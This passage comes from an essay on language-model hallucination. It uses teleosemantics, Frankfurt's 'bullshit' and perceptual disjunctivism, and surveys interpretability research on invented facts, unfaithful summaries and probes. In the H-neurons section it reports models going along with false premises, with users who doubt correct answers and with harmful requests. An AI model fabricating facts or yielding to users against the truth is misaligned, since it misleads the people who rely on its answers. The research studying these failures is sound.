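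Appealing to deployment functions also means giving up one of the original aims of teleosemantics, which was to explain how meaning arises in nature without assuming minds that already have intentions. That is a serious loss for a theory of what frogs represent, but it matters less for chatbots, because their designers and users clearly have intentions.

### Bullshit and missing propositions

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) object to "hallucination" because it suggests that a chatbot tries to perceive the world and fails. They prefer "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech by people who don't care whether what they say is true, unlike liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Hicks and his co-authors argue that ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which requires indifference to truth but no intention to mislead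 anyone about what the speaker is doing.

In teleosemantic terms, their claim is that ChatGPT's function is to produce text that reads as if a person had written it, and that truth is no part of this function. If so, a wrong birthday is neither a misrepresentation nor a malfunction, and a correct birthday is a success only as convincing text. All of a chatbot's false statements would then be the same kind of thing, but its true statements would be that kind of thing too.

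The claim fits a model that has only been through pretraining. It fits a finished chatbot less well, if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that developers also select for accuracy. If chatbots were completely indifferent to truth, it would also be hard to explain why GPT-5-mini mostly declined to answer the questions it would have got wrong. Hicks and his co-authors could answer that raters like cautious-sounding replies. But a model would not learn from that preference alone which questions to be cautious about.

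Mácha agrees that hallucination resembles bullshit, but he argues that a language model cannot disregard the truth as human bullshitters do, because it has no concept of truth. Human bullshitters understand what truth is and could speak truthfully if they chose.

He traces this to two problems. The *truth source problem* is that neither the training data nor the user's prompt is reliably true. The *truth representation problem* is that a model represents the meaning of tokens, but only whole propositions, such as "Paris is the capital of France", can be true or false. Solving one would not solve the other, because a model trained only on true sentences might still be unable to represent them as true, and a model that could represent propositions would gain little from unreliable data. Mácha blames the truth representation problem for invented claims that appear nowhere in the training data.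 He proposes building atomic propositions, the simplest statements that can be true or false, into the model's basic layer of vectors.

Othello-GPT is evidence against the strongest form of this view. "This square is empty" can be true or false, and the model learned to encode such facts without any special layer for propositions. Mácha could reply that a board game is far simpler than the world, and that a large language model may have no comparable encoding for most of what it writes about.

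His proposal would also not be enough to correct the birthday error. Even a model that represented propositions perfectly would lack the date if its training data did. The new layer would help only if the model could use it to detect that the date was missing, and had been trained to abstain when it was.

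## Whether accurate and hallucinated outputs share a kind, on a disjunctivist account

In the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, Hicks and his co-authors argue that ChatGPT is always bullshitting, "even when it says true things". Andrej Karpathy, then an AI developer at OpenAI, made a similar claim about large language models (LLMs) in December 2023, remarking that, in some sense, "hallucination is all LLMs do" (quoted in Willison 2023). If that is right, a chatbot's correct answers and its hallucinations are the same kind of output, and they differ only in whether they match the facts.

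Philosophers of perception have a parallel debate about whether seeing a dagger and having a matching hallucination of one are experiences of the same basic kind. The *common kind claim* is that they are, and *disjunctivists* reject it. Their theory is about conscious experience, so using it to sort a chatbot's answers extends it beyond its subject. Nobody seems to have published an application of it to AI models.

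### The argument from hallucination

Before murdering King Duncan, Macbeth hallucinates a dagger floating in the air. Macpherson, in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Hallucination*, sets out an argument that starts from cases like this and ends with a claim about all perception. Applied to Macbeth, it runs as follows:

1. Macbeth is not aware of any physical dagger.
2. He is nevertheless aware of something, which must be a mental object. Philosophers call it a *sense-datum*.
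3. If two experiences are indistinguishable from the inside, they are the same kind of mental state.
4. If two experiences are the same kind of mental state and one involves awareness of a sense-datum, so does the other.
5. For every case of seeing, there is a possible hallucination that is indistinguishable from it.
6. Therefore, someone who sees a real dagger is also aware of a sense-datum.

This argument helped make the sense-data theory dominant in the first half of the twentieth century. Critics reply that Macbeth may only seem to be aware of something. A version more popular today avoids this objection by replacing awareness of a mental object with representation. Macbeth's experience represents the world as containing a dagger, so an indistinguishable experience of a real dagger must represent the world in the same way.

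Both versions assume that indistinguishable experiences are of the same kind. The way vision works gives this assumption some support. Light from a dagger stimulates the eye, the eye stimulates the brain, and an experience follows. If a scientist could put the brain into the same state directly, it seems the same experience would follow with no dagger present.

### Why disjunctivists reject the common kind claim

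Many disjunctivists are *naïve realists*. They think that when someone sees a dagger, the dagger is part of the experience as well as a cause of it. Macbeth's hallucination has no dagger to be part of it, so on their view it must have a different nature, even if he could never tell the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) explains that disjunctivists can still allow that the two experiences have something in common. On one formulation, they deny only that whatever the experiences share is what seeing fundamentally is.

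Disjunctivism gets its name from the "either/or" statements of J. M. Hinton, who introduced the theory in 1967. Hinton thought that people who say "I seem to see a flash of light" may be claiming only that they either see a flash or are having the illusion of one. That doesn't commit them to any event that happens in both cases. Hinton's explanation of how we could confuse two experiences with no feature in common is that they might merely *seem* to have one.

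Paul Snowdon, who developed the theory further, found a gap in this argument. "She wrote down either 2 or an odd prime number" is an either/or statement equivalent to "She wrote down a prime number", and prime numbers are a single kind. So being able to describe something with an "or" does not show that it is two kinds of thing. Snowdon thought Hinton had shown only that our ordinary talk about how things seem doesn't commit us to the common kind claim.

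John McDowell rejects the claim because of what it implies about knowledge. If seeing and hallucinating were the same from the subject's point of view, someone looking at a real dagger might have no better grounds for believing it is there than Macbeth had for believing in his hallucinated one. McDowell replies that in an appearance, either a fact is visible to the subject or it merely appears to be, and that the first gives better grounds for belief. Crispin Wright objects that this does not answer a sceptic, who can accept the distinction and still ask how anyone knows which kind of appearance they are having.

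M. G. F. Martin appeals to introspection. When we attend to what it is like to see a tree, we seem to find the tree itself and its colours. Naïve realists can say that the experience is as it seems when we really see a tree, and that only hallucinations are not. Martin thinks their opponents have to say that no experience is as it seems, which he considers a bigger problem. Many of those opponents reply that an experience can seem this way simply because it represents a tree.

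### Whether the real object explains anything

People duck when a rock seems to fly at them, whether they see the rock or hallucinate it. Scott Sturgeon argues that the obvious explanation is a mental state common to both cases.

This leads to the *screening-off* objection. Suppose hallucinating a rock involves the same brain state as seeing one. Any mental event that this brain state produces in the hallucination should also occur when the rock is real. If that event is enough to explain why the hallucinating person ducks, it should also explain why the person who sees the rock ducks. The relation to the actual rock, which naïve realists consider so important, then seems to explain nothing further.

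Martin replies that we cannot describe the experience in such a hallucination positively. We can say what it is like only by saying that introspection cannot distinguish it from seeing a rock. Seeing a rock has this property too, so a critic could claim that the property does the screening off. Martin answers that the property's power to explain depends on that of seeing a rock. It explains why someone ducks only because seeing a rock would explain it.

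Many philosophers find this account of hallucination too thin. Susanna Siegel gives the example of a dog that cannot make judgements about its own experiences. The dog can never know by introspection that it is not seeing a tomato, but that doesn't mean it is hallucinating one. Martin responds that we should not understand "indistinguishable" in terms of what a particular creature can judge, much as we can call something invisible without having a particular viewer in mind.

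Mark Johnston proposes a compromise, in which seeing and hallucinating share a core but differ in an important way. In both, a person is aware of the same arrangement of colours and shapes, but in seeing, a real object has them.

### The claim that everything a model writes is hallucination

Karpathy calls language models "dream machines". A prompt starts the dream, the model's hazy memory of its training documents guides it, and the result is usually useful. People call the result a hallucination only when it turns out to be false.

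The best argument for this view is that a model generates true and false sentences by the same procedure, and no step compares a sentence with the world. If one of DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday had been right, the model would have picked that date the same way it picked the wrong ones. True and false outputs would therefore differ only in their relation to the facts, as seeing and hallucinating do according to the common kind claim. *Language Without Propositions* supports a similar conclusion, since a model that cannot represent truth cannot use it to decide what to write.

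Hicks and his co-authors agree that true and false outputs are alike, but they think the word "hallucination" suits only someone like Macbeth, whose eyesight normally represents the world well but fails once.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth calls human perception a "controlled hallucination" because the brain constructs a model of reality rather than simply receiving it. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) suggests that AI systems might similarly produce controlled hallucinations as they adapt to their data. But the word "controlled" brings back the difference between seeing and hallucinating, because a real dagger controls what we see when we look at it, whereas Macbeth saw a dagger when none was there.

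The argument's main weakness is that it describes the process too coarsely. A pharmacist who looks up a dose and one who guesses it may both write "5 mg" with the same hand movements, even though they got the number in different ways. Similarly, a model may pick a token in the same way whether the probabilities behind it come from information about the particular fact or from general patterns in such answers.

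There is also a practical objection, which Wyatt discusses in *Output first*. Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) argue that a theory of AI bullshit should apply to some outputs but not others. In one of Wyatt's examples, ChatGPT lists five articles that don't exist, while Claude finds real flaws in a philosopher's draft. Hicks and his co-authors have to call both bullshit. Gunkel and Coghlan also point out that models tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it.

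Wyatt would judge the output alone. On his account, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. This test separates the invented articles from the useful report, but it treats a lucky guess and a learned answer alike if they help the user equally.

Karpathy's claim is narrower than the slogan. According to The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy*, he calls a language model "100% dreaming" and a search engine, which can only return existing content, "0% dreaming". He accepts that hallucination is a problem for assistants, which he says are more than the bare model, and suggests basing their answers on retrieved documents. So even on his view, it matters how far an output depends on a source.

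### Three answers to one question

The alternative to Karpathy's view is to sort outputs by whether they depend on the fact, document or image they are about. A simple test is whether the output would have changed to match if the evidence had been different.

Šekrst asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, who the last survivor of the Titanic was. The correct answer is Millvina Dean, who died in 2009. The answers varied with the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At low temperatures the answer was Dean, but at higher ones GPT-3.5 sometimes named Violet Jessop or Eva Hart, survivors who died earlier.

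Three simpler models might answer the same question. The first was trained on many obituaries of Dean and outputs her name. If someone else had been the last survivor, the obituaries would have reported that, and the model would have output that person's name instead. The second was trained only on a list of the roughly 700 survivors and outputs a name from it at random, which happens to be Dean's. It would have been just as likely to output her name if she had died decades earlier. The third was trained on the same list and also outputs a name at random, but gets Jessop's.

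The second model's answer is accurate by luck. Philosophers recognise a similar case in perception, which Macpherson calls a *veridical hallucination*. Macbeth might hallucinate a dagger at the very spot where a real dagger of exactly that type happened to be hanging. His experience would be accurate, but he still wouldn't be seeing the real dagger.

Some AI researchers have reached the same conclusion. Šekrst cites a definition under which a response is a hallucination if it cannot be fully verified against its source, even if parts of it are true. Maynez and colleagues likewise counted the correct "2016" as a hallucination.

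An answer can also depend on its sources and still be wrong. If every obituary had mistakenly named Eva Hart, a model that learned from them would name her too. Its answer would depend on the obituaries, even though what they said did not depend on the facts. Anyone applying the test therefore has to say whether an answer must depend on the sources or on the facts.

| Answer | True? | Depends on the training texts? | Depends on the fact? |
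|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, learned from obituaries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dean, picked at random | Yes | Only for the list of names | No |
| Jessop, picked at random | No | Only for the list of names | No |
| Hart, learned from mistaken obituaries | No | Yes | No |

Dependence helps answer the screening-off objection, at least for models. The weights and the prompt explain why a model writes "Dean" on one occasion, but to explain why it gives the right answer for one shipwreck after another, we also have to mention the facts and the texts that report them. The random guesser, by contrast, would almost always be wrong about the next shipwreck.

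A defender of the common kind claim could accept all of this. The philosopher H. P. Grice imagined someone who faces a clock while a neuroscientist stimulates their brain to make them hallucinate one. Grice concluded that the person does not see the clock, because the clock isn't causing the experience in the right way. On his view, the same kind of experience could count as seeing if it had the right cause. Karpathy could likewise say that the learned and lucky answers are the same kind of output with different causes. Snowdon objects that Grice's argument takes the common kind claim for granted, because the person's experience might be of a different kind from seeing.

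For AI, little depends on who wins this dispute. Whatever we decide about their fundamental kind, learned answers are worth separating from lucky ones by Boyd's standard, because we can trust a model on similar questions if it learned the answer, but not if it got lucky.

However, the outputs of real models do not always fit one of these cases. Suppose a model gives Dean a probability of 60% and Hart 30%. The evidence has raised Dean's probability far above one in 700, but which name the software picks is still partly luck. Šekrst's results may reflect something like this, since changing the temperature changed the answer without changing what the model had learned. An output's dependence on the evidence is therefore a matter of degree, whereas strict disjunctivism requires accurate and hallucinated outputs to be of two separate kinds.

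The test is easiest to run when the model has a source to follow. Someone could edit the BBC's story so that Luke Littler loses his semi-final and check whether Apple's software still announces that he has won the championship. If it does, the claim does not depend on the story, and the same alert would have been right by luck if the story had been about Littler winning the final. For facts learned in training, researchers would have to train another model on altered texts, which is expensive for a large model but feasible for a small one. They would have to alter every relevant text, because a well-known fact appears in many places and changing one obituary might have no effect.

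The answer also has to change for the right reason. In Simhi and colleagues' experiments, Llama switched from the polar bear to the Arctic fox even though the evidence about Greenland had not changed, so the switch showed instability rather than dependence.

The test does not make hallucination a single failure. DeepSeek-V3's guess at the birthday and the Littler alert both lack dependence on the relevant fact, but they may lack it for different reasons, just as one clock may stop because of a flat battery and another because of a broken gear.

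### Misdescribed and invented content

Philosophers distinguish hallucination from *illusion*, in which someone perceives a real object but gets some feature of it wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, people see two lines of equal length, but one looks longer because of the arrowheads at its ends. In a hallucination, the person perceives no real object. An inaccurate experience is therefore not always a hallucination. A hallucination can also be accurate by luck, as when Macbeth hallucinates a dagger and a matching one happens to be in front of him.

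AI errors can be divided similarly into those that misdescribe something in the evidence and those that invent something that is not there. Šekrst gives the example of a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source gives 2019. The approval is real but the date is wrong, so the error resembles an illusion. So does the Littler alert, which misreported a real win as a different one. ChatGPT's five non-existent articles are closer to a hallucination.

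The title of Šekrst's paper happens to suggest a comparison between illusion and hallucination, though Šekrst does not make it. A fata morgana is a mirage in which layers of warm and cold air distort the view of a distant ship or coast. Because the ship or coast is real, a philosopher would call the mirage an illusion.

The distinction does not match the one between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. Šekrst's example of an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, where the source does not mention any. The model may have learned this from another text rather than invented it.

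Some cases are hard to classify. A non-existent refrigerator in a caption resembles an illusion if the image encoder misread a cupboard, but a hallucination if it came from the language model's prior. A similar difficulty arises in perception with the Hermann grid, where grey patches seem to flicker where the white lines between black squares cross. Macpherson finds it hard to decide whether people misperceive the white crossings or hallucinate the patches.

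The wrong birthday is mixed in another way, because Adam Kalai is real but the date is invented. It resembles what philosophers call a *partial hallucination*, such as seeing a real table and hallucinating a pink rat on it. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who sees a green object as blue is hallucinating the blueness.

Disjunctivists disagree about where illusion belongs. Snowdon groups it with seeing, because there is something that looks a certain way to the person. McDowell seems to group it with hallucination, as a mere appearance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may be partly because Snowdon asks what it takes to perceive an object, while McDowell asks what perception lets us know.

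People who work with AI also have different interests. Someone deciding whether to trust a news alert can group the Littler error with inventions, since both would mislead a reader. An engineer might instead group it with accurate summaries, because the software used at least part of the article. The engineer would then look for where the semi-final became the championship, rather than for a missing source.

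### Pictures generated from noise

The comparison with illusion fails for most generated pictures. When a diffusion model generates, from noise, a picture of an imaginary person waving a six-fingered hand, the extra finger cannot be an illusion, because there is no real hand for the model to get wrong. If we call the picture a hallucination because it has no object, we must say the same of a picture of an imaginary person with five fingers on each hand. The common kind claim is most plausible here, because neither the good picture nor the bad one is connected to any particular hand.

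Generated images of five-fingered and six-fingered hands may still differ in how they depend on hands in general. If every hand in the training pictures had four fingers, the generator would presumably draw four. A normal five-fingered hand therefore depends on evidence about what hands look like. A sixth finger may mean that this dependence failed at some point, but we would have to know how the network produced the finger to be sure.

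The distinction applies again when a picture is of a real person. Baker and Kanade's program enlarged blurred photographs of actual faces. If it drew a crooked nose where the blurred input showed a straight one, that would be like an illusion. The input held almost no evidence about the eyes, so the eyes the program drew would be closer to a hallucination, and if they looked right, that would be mostly luck.

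### What carries over from people to models

The disjunctivists' own arguments mostly do not apply to AI. Martin relies on what we can learn about conscious experience through introspection, and Šekrst notes that AI hallucinations do not, so far, correspond to any mental state or subjective experience. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that chatbots do not hallucinate even metaphorically.

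Naïve realism has no obvious counterpart either. The BBC's story was part of the input when Apple's software wrote the false alert, and it would also have been part of the input for a correct one, so having the source in the input does not by itself make an output accurate. Martin's claim that hallucinations cannot be described in positive terms does not apply to models, because engineers can describe the procedure that produces a false answer, and the same procedure produces true ones.

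Johnston's compromise therefore fits language models better than strict disjunctivism or Karpathy's slogan. A model produces true and false answers by the same procedure, but they can differ in how far the evidence determines them. McDowell's concern with knowledge also applies if the chatbot's user takes the perceiver's place. A user who believes the lucky answer about Millvina Dean has a true belief, but no better grounds for it than a user who believes the guess about Violet Jessop.

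Disjunctivists are also right that we should not infer that two things share a nature just because they are indistinguishable. The learned answer and the lucky one contain the same words, so a reader can't tell them apart, but the processes that produced them may still differ. Researchers can examine those processes in a model, though they might find less difference than the disjunctivist expects, since some false answers seem to be processed much like true ones. Even a probe that separates true answers from false ones, as Simhi and colleagues' probes partly did, would not test for dependence unless it also separated the correct answers a model had learned from those it had guessed.

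## Whether fabrication and unfaithfulness share a mechanism inside language models

Researchers have mostly looked for the mechanisms behind invented facts and unfaithful answers in small open-weight models rather than in the systems that produced Adam Kalai's false birthdays and the Littler alert.

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. *Attention heads* move information between positions in the text, for example from a person's name to the place where the answer will begin. A *feed-forward network* then processes each position separately, and it seems to store much of what the model learned in training. The units of this network are called *neurons*.

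### A false sense of familiarity

One explanation of fabrication starts with whether the model recognises the name in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many directions, some with a recognisable meaning. They found directions, called *known-entity features*, that indicate whether the model can recall facts about an entity such as an athlete or a film.

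Ferrando and colleagues altered these features in a chat model and made it refuse questions about entities it knew, and invent details about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They had found the features in the base model, before post-training, so post-training seems to have reused a signal that pretraining created. This counts against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that a transformer has no internal state that corresponds to not knowing.

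Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported similar features in 2025. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) says both teams found that these features help determine whether a model attempts an answer or abstains. In Anthropic's account, the model refuses by default, and familiarity with a name switches the refusal off. The model can fabricate an answer when the name is familiar but it lacks the requested fact. For example, a model might recognise Adam Kalai's name, which appears on many research papers, without having learned his birthday. With the refusal switched off, it would give a plausible date.

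This account is hard to extend to the Littler alert. The article contained the facts, so there was no reason to refuse, and recognising Luke Littler's name would not have been a mistake. Recognition could still contribute to errors indirectly. Ferrando and colleagues found that the directions they identified disrupt the attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. The recognition signal may therefore also affect how much stored knowledge reaches the answer, and in a summary that knowledge can conflict with the source.

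### Competition between the text and stored knowledge

*ReDeEP* (2024) traces unfaithful answers to this kind of conflict. In models that answer from retrieved documents, it identifies attention heads, called *copying heads*, that carry information from the supplied text into the answer, and certain feed-forward layers that add knowledge stored in the weights. When a model hallucinated, the copying heads used the text less well and the feed-forward layers added more stored knowledge than when the model knew the true answer.

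The method gives each answer two scores. One measures how much the model draws on the supplied text, based on its attention. The other measures how much the model's prediction changes when the feed-forward layers add their output. A weighted combination of the two predicts whether the answer is unfaithful. *SEReDeEP* (2025) develops the same approach, and *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) describes a newer method, LUMINA, that also compares a response's use of the text with its use of stored knowledge.

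On this account, stored knowledge may have outweighed the word "semi-final" in the Littler alert.

The detection results are weaker evidence for this than they first appeared. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) re-examined ReDeEP on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people marked the unsupported passages. On responses from Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC measures how well a classifier separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

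But RAGTruth mixes three tasks, and 86% of that model's descriptions of structured data contained hallucinations, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that called every data description a hallucination scored 0.71. Within each task, ReDeEP scored only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and, worse than chance, 0.40 on data descriptions. Most of ReDeEP's overall score could therefore come from telling the tasks apart.

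The competition may still be real. Dubanowska and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers disabled attention heads that retrieve information, and the model hallucinated more. This is more direct evidence than a detector's score because the researchers changed the component and observed the effect.

On these accounts, fabrication and unfaithfulness are different failures. A model that invents a birthday lacks the answer and fails to withhold a guess, whereas a model that summarises a document unfaithfully has the answer in its source but gives too much weight to something other than the source. The two failures could still share a mechanism if one component made the model favour a satisfying answer in both cases, regardless of the evidence.

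### A small set of neurons that predicts errors

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, think they have found such a component. They gave six open-weight models quiz questions from TriviaQA, asking each question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without abstaining.

They then measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the words of its answer. For neuron j, the measure is ‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖, where h is the output of the whole feed-forward network in that layer and hⱼ is the part that comes from neuron j. They trained a linear classifier to predict wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights, fewer than 0.1% of the total, "H-neurons".

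The classifiers distinguished correct from incorrect answers to new TriviaQA questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions, with 66% to 76% accuracy. On questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine's manufacturer, accuracy was 72% to 97% for five of the models but only 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, which was worse than with random neurons.

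To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. In four tests, the models faced questions based on a false premise (such as one about a cat's feathers), passages containing false information, users who doubted a correct answer, and requests for harmful help. Turning the neurons up generally made the models go along with the prompt more often, and turning them down had the opposite effect, though the trend was uneven in some models.

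Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode *over-compliance*, a tendency to give people what they ask for even when the answer is false or unsafe. On this view, a chatbot asked for someone's birthday invents one because the user wants an answer.

The classifiers also predicted errors in the base models, and post-training had changed the neurons' weights relatively little. The researchers take this as support for Kalai and colleagues' view that hallucination originates in pretraining. However, the finding fits the idea of over-compliance less well, because a base model has not yet been trained to satisfy users. The classifiers may be detecting something simpler, such as uncertainty about the next word.

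The study also leaves open whether fabrication and unfaithfulness share a mechanism. None of the questions used to find the neurons and test the classifiers came with a source text, so the classifiers detect wrong answers that the model gives from memory. Only the test with false passages involved a source, and it counted following the source as the error.

### Whether the same neurons recur

If H-neurons were a general mechanism of hallucination, a classifier trained on one domain should work on others. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on six tasks, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested each classifier on every task. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task a classifier was trained on but only 0.563 on the others. They conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature and involves different neurons in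 different domains.

However, they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, and some of their tasks had little to do with the usual meaning of the word. The model had to label the sentiment of financial news in one task, make moral judgements in another, and decide whether computer code had a security flaw in a third. A model that calls a neutral sentence positive has misclassified it, but it hasn't invented a fact or departed from a source in the usual sense, so we would not expect a detector of invented facts to catch such errors.

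Even without those three tasks, the results don't support a universal signature. The other tasks were trivia, law and school science, and classifiers transferred between trivia and either of the other two scored only 0.53 to 0.60. Transfer between law and science was better, at about 0.7 in both directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both subjects rely on structured logical reasoning. But the law and science tests are also both multiple-choice, while the trivia questions are open-ended, so the classifiers may have responded to the answer format rather than the subject.

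*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, a replication by Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), supports that suspicion. They used two related models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, and three sets of open-ended factual questions. For Gemma, classifiers trained on one set and tested on another scored between 0.63 and 0.87. A classifier trained on trivia did better on biomedical questions than on trivia. The signal can therefore carry over to a new subject, at least when the format stays the same.

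The replication confirmed that a few neurons can predict errors, but it did not show that the selected neurons are special. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with unselected ones. A method limited to a few predictors will pick almost arbitrarily among such near-duplicates, because they predict errors about equally well. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, the chosen sets overlapped only moderately.

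The classifiers trained on trivia and biomedical questions shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce. The biomedical classifier shared none with a third classifier, trained on web search questions, yet the web search classifier scored 0.81 on the biomedical questions. Two classifiers can therefore use different neurons to detect much the same signal, so a lack of shared neurons does not show that the mechanisms differ.

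Neither study found that these neurons cause wrong answers. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched them off, the error rate changed by only about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When Cavus and colleagues switched them off in Gemma, accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. They take this as evidence of causal control, but if the neurons caused hallucinations, accuracy should have risen. These results do not strictly conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who measured compliance with prompts rather than accuracy. Vaddi and Vaddi think the neurons indicate hallucination but do not control it.

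### Wrong answers that resemble correct recall

A marker of this kind may not indicate falsehood. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly show whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B about 12,300 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. A large change meant the answer depended on something the model associated with that name. For instance, a model might complete the sentence with "Chicago" because Obama's name appears so often with that city. They called such errors *associated hallucinations*. If blocking the name made little difference, the model was probably supplying a plausible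 city with little information about the person, and they called the error *unassociated*.

About 16% of Llama's wrong answers were associated. Inside the model, these looked much like correct answers, because the same layers mattered and information from the name reached the answer just as strongly. Probes of Llama's internal states separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but for associated errors the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.69.

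Training Llama to refuse showed the same difference. It refused 82% of new questions of the same type after training on unassociated errors, but only 33% after training on associated errors.

Part of the resemblance comes from the sorting method. Cheang and colleagues used attention to the name to define associated errors, so those errors were bound to show strong attention to it. But interfering with other parts of the model that played no role in the sorting gave similar results. The line between the groups may still be arbitrary, because dependence on a name is a matter of degree and the researchers drew the line at the average change for correct answers.

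Like the errors in Hu and colleagues' Scientist QA, the error about Obama's birthplace may therefore have more in common with the Littler alert than with the error about Adam Kalai's birthday. Researchers could test this by repeating Cheang and colleagues' interventions on summaries and checking whether unfaithful summaries also resemble correct recall.

### Carrying a detector from one error to the other

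A more direct test is to train a detector on errors made without a source text and see whether it catches unfaithful answers. The most encouraging result comes from *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, in which Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for simple true and false statements about topics such as cities, animals and inventors. The probes did better than chance at separating right from wrong answers to questions about a supplied passage, and good summaries from unfaithful ones.

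The probes detected something the model had learned. They scored 1.0 on one set of statements, but only 0.50 to 0.58 after Bao and colleagues replaced the model's weights with random numbers. More capable models also tended to represent truth more consistently. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on all six topics in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Researchers usually study small models, which may explain some of the failures to find a general signal.

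Yet the summary test does not show that the probes compare a summary with its source. The unfaithful summaries came from Maynez and colleagues' annotated collection, in which most of the unsupported additions were also factually false. A probe that detected only factual errors could flag many of these summaries without using the article. Differences in style could also have helped the probes separate the two groups, because most summaries in that collection were machine-written, whereas the good ones came from the BBC's own writers.

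Rathmayr and colleagues report a less encouraging comparison. Their probes read the activations of an "observer", a separate language model given the source, the question and a finished response. Probes trained on responses that people had checked against a source scored 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth. Probes trained on whether answers given without a source were correct scored only 0.64 to 0.72. Other differences between the two groups of probes explain part of this gap. But the lower scores are not evidence of a shared signal, because response length alone scored 0.66.

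Their method also illustrates why we can learn little about mechanism from a successful detector. The observer did not write the responses, so its activations cannot show what went wrong in the model that did. The probe worked on text from six different models because the text and its source contain enough information for another model to detect a mismatch.

A failed transfer is also hard to interpret. Dubanowska and colleagues trained several detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages. The detectors' AUROC scores were between 0.48 and 0.55, close to chance. Both datasets involve a source text, so the detectors failed to transfer even between two sets of faithfulness errors. A detector trained on fabrications might likewise fail on summaries because it learned quirks of its training data, even if fabrication and unfaithfulness share a mechanism.

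RAGTruth has many such quirks. Its data-description task supplies the facts in JSON, a format for structured data, and Dubanowska and colleagues found that a simple probe could identify that task perfectly from the model's activations. They recommend that researchers stop looking for a general detector and study narrower problems, such as whether a model has stored knowledge of an entity and how it switches between stored knowledge and the supplied text.

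Some hallucination detectors also detect other kinds of error, so their success doesn't show that hallucination has its own mechanism. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. With Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe scored 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that generates several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning. But the probes also detected wrong answers to maths problems. A probe that detected only hallucination should not flag ordinary maths errors, so these probes may be detecting a more general sign that the model is unsure or making a mistake.

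### When repeating a falsehood is correct

The false-passage test in Gao and colleagues' study raises a different problem, because how an answer is judged depends on what the model is supposed to do. The test comes from FaithEval, a benchmark that measures whether models are faithful to the text they receive. In the part Gao and colleagues used, the model has to answer from passages that contain fabricated facts.

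Suppose a passage says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Under FaithEval's answer key, "Sydney" would be correct because it follows the passage. Gao and colleagues count the same answer as over-compliance because the model has accepted a falsehood. If the model answers "Canberra", it has resisted misinformation by their standard but made a faithfulness error by FaithEval's. In their chart's caption, Gao and colleagues call the FaithEval figure "accuracy" but note that lower scores are better.

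Turning the H-neurons up therefore generally made the models more faithful by FaithEval's standard, but also more likely to invent details about a cat's feathers. Turning them down would reduce fabrication but make the models less faithful. This counts against the idea that H-neurons are the shared mechanism of fabrication and unfaithfulness, because changing a shared mechanism should reduce both errors. However, the test used only false passages. The conflict might disappear with an accurate source, such as the BBC's story, because following the text would also mean telling the truth.

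Bao and colleagues draw the same distinction when they note that following a false text is acceptable if the task is to stay faithful to it, but not if the task is to be factually correct. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the two evaluations use different conflict policies. Until researchers choose a policy, they can't say whether a component that makes a model follow the text it is given causes hallucinations or prevents them.

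The same ambiguity affects the best evidence that the two errors have separate mechanisms. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) compared pairs of models trained on the same data. The Pythia models use attention, which can access any earlier word. The Mamba models use a *state-space* design, which carries forward a running summary of the text. The researchers put a false statement about one of 111 well-known facts in a short text and asked the models about that fact.

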